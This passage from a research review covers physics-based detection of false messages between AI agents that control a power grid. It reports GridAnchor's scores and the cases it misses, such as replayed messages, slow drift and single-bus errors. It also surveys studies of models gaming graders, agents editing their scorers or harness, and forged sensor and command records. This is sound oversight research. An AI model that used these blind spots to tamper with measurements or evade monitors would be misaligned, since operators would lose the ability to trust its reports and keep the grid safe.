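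Each agent treats the others' messages as measurements, so one false number can lead to an unsafe action. In the worst simulated case, the third agent's message contained a number in the wrong units. The voltage at seven buses rose by as much as 6.7% above normal, past the 5% limit, although every meter worked correctly.

GridAnchor is a program between the agents and the network that checks the agents' messages against physics. At each bus with a voltage meter, it compares the meter reading, the voltage that the second agent claims, and the voltage implied by the forecast. The last comes from a linear approximation of the network's equations, much like H in state estimation. In an invented example, the meter reads 1.02 times the normal voltage, the second agent also claims 1.02, and the forecast implies 1.05. The meter and the claim agree, and both differ from the forecast by 0.03, so the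 forecast is probably wrong.

Only 16 buses have voltage meters, so GridAnchor uses other comparisons too. It checks whether the forecasts add up to the power measured at the substation, whether the third agent's action would have the effect the agent claims, and whether a value has changed oddly since the last step. A neural network combines the residuals from all the comparisons into a score for each claim. GridAnchor sets its alarm thresholds using days without injected errors, which gives it a known false alarm rate.

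#### GridAnchor's score and its rivals

Bahi and Masrur tested GridAnchor by corrupting the agents' messages in eight ways, including swapping the values of two buses, reversing signs, repeating old messages and making values drift slowly. They scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.04 because 3.7% of the scored messages were false.

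| Detector | All messages | Forecasts | Voltage estimates | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder, trained on normal messages | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Self-consistency | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Fixed plausibility rules | 0.742 | 0.673 | 0.839 | 0.739 |
| Standard bad-data tests | 0.576 | 0.357 | 0.874 | 0.605 |
| Isolation forest, another anomaly detector | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.685 | 0.436 |
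| Simulation of the network | 0.458 | 0.051 | 0.870 | 0.662 |
| Self-consistency, with tolerances | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |

GridAnchor did significantly better than four of the first six rivals, but its small lead over the autoencoder could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.014 to 0.032). Physics helped most with voltage estimates and actions, because the network's equations tie both closely to the meters.

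The self-consistency check doesn't use physics. It compares a message with the same forecast or estimate from five separately trained copies of an agent, or with five answers from the language model, and flags the message if it differs from them. The check was at a disadvantage in the main comparison because the researchers counted a message as false only if its error exceeded a set tolerance, and GridAnchor had learned those tolerances in training. When they gave the tolerances to the self-consistency check as well, its overall score rose to 0.874, above GridAnchor's, though that difference could also be chance.

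Self-consistency works here because the researchers corrupted the message after the agent produced it, and the copies stayed honest. If an AI misreported on purpose, copies with the same training might misreport in the same way. When the forecaster itself made a mistake in the experiment, the copies often made it too, and the check flagged only 19.4% of these errors.

#### Errors that leave no trace

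GridAnchor caught only 26.9% of the forecaster's own errors in predicting demand. These errors usually concern a single bus, where a change in demand has almost no effect on the meter readings at that moment. The main scores exclude these natural errors. When Bahi and Masrur counted them, GridAnchor's score fell from 0.846 to 0.457 and the autoencoder's fell to 0.489.

Injected errors that repeated part or all of a message from an hour or a day earlier were even harder to detect. The repeated values agreed with one another, as replayed sensor readings do, and the network often hadn't changed enough for the meter readings to conflict with them. GridAnchor scored 0.224 on these messages. In a separate run, its score on them fell from 0.17 to 0.04 when its training examples included no repeated messages. It scored 0.438 on slow drifts, but that result varied greatly between training runs.

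Bahi and Masrur didn't add a watermark or change the network's settings, so their results don't show whether doing either would expose old messages. They suggest comparing redundant forecasts or using a longer record.

False alarms also clustered around real errors. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, GridAnchor wrongly flagged 5.07% of correct claims when nobody had injected an error, but 16.74% of correct claims that shared a time step with a false one. A false claim disturbs the residuals of its neighbours, as a faulty meter does. GridAnchor still identified the right agent as the source in 82.2% of the time steps with an injected error.

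When GridAnchor could also correct the agents' actions, it kept every bus within its voltage limits on all 16 test days. Without protection, voltages were outside the limits 0.07% of the time. The standard bad-data tests reduced this to 0.0002% with the same correction procedure, despite their much lower detection score. Many of the errors they missed were presumably harmless, since only three of the 257 errors that the researchers injected into the first two agents led to an unsafe action.

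### How far these tests are from the proposal

A full trial of the vault proposal would need an AI that tampers on purpose and knows about the test, and a physical system whose response the overseer can predict. No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions.

| Study | What the overseer changes | Source of the false result | Physical system | Does the AI know of the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
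| Helff and colleagues | Names in a puzzle | Model games the grader | None | Not told, but one copy trained against it |
| Akter and colleagues, language models | Format and wording of an answer | Model games the judge | None | Yes, in one experiment |
| Atinafu and Cohen | Nothing | Scripts and agents edit the scorer | None | No |
| Roth and colleagues, games and programming | Adds chances to cheat | Model cheats | None | No, though some prompts warn against cheating |
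| Bahi and Masrur | Nothing | Researchers inject errors | Simulated power network | No |

Only Atinafu and Cohen study direct tampering with a measurement, and the physical equivalent of their approach would be a camera the AI can't touch. Bahi and Masrur's agents had no reason to deceive anyone. An AI that did could target the values the meters can't check, so the detection rates for random errors probably overstate how often GridAnchor would catch it.

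Two other papers from late 2026 cover different parts of the gap. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that can rewrite the code around them, including the code that evaluates them. Each version inherits the previous one's changes, so tampering can accumulate. The tampering is deliberate, but it happens only in software. *ConfGuard* (2026) checks a language model's decisions about machine maintenance against sensor data and the machine's physical limits. The attackers are outsiders who try to mislead the model by planting text in documents or altering the sensor data.

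Such attackers may not need to replay old data. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that generative models can produce new sensor readings that are physically consistent and get past standard anomaly detectors. They conclude that detection alone isn't enough to support safety-critical decisions.

*BALLAST* (2026) combines moving target defence with a physical check for industrial control systems. The check compares the change in a tank's liquid volume with the change that the valve and pump commands should have caused. If a tank should gain 10 litres a minute but its level sensor shows no change, something is wrong with the sensor or the record of commands. *BALLAST* leaves out the case where an attacker alters the readings and the command records together so that they still agree, because this requires access to both the stored data and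 the control logic. An AI that runs the plant might have that access from the start.
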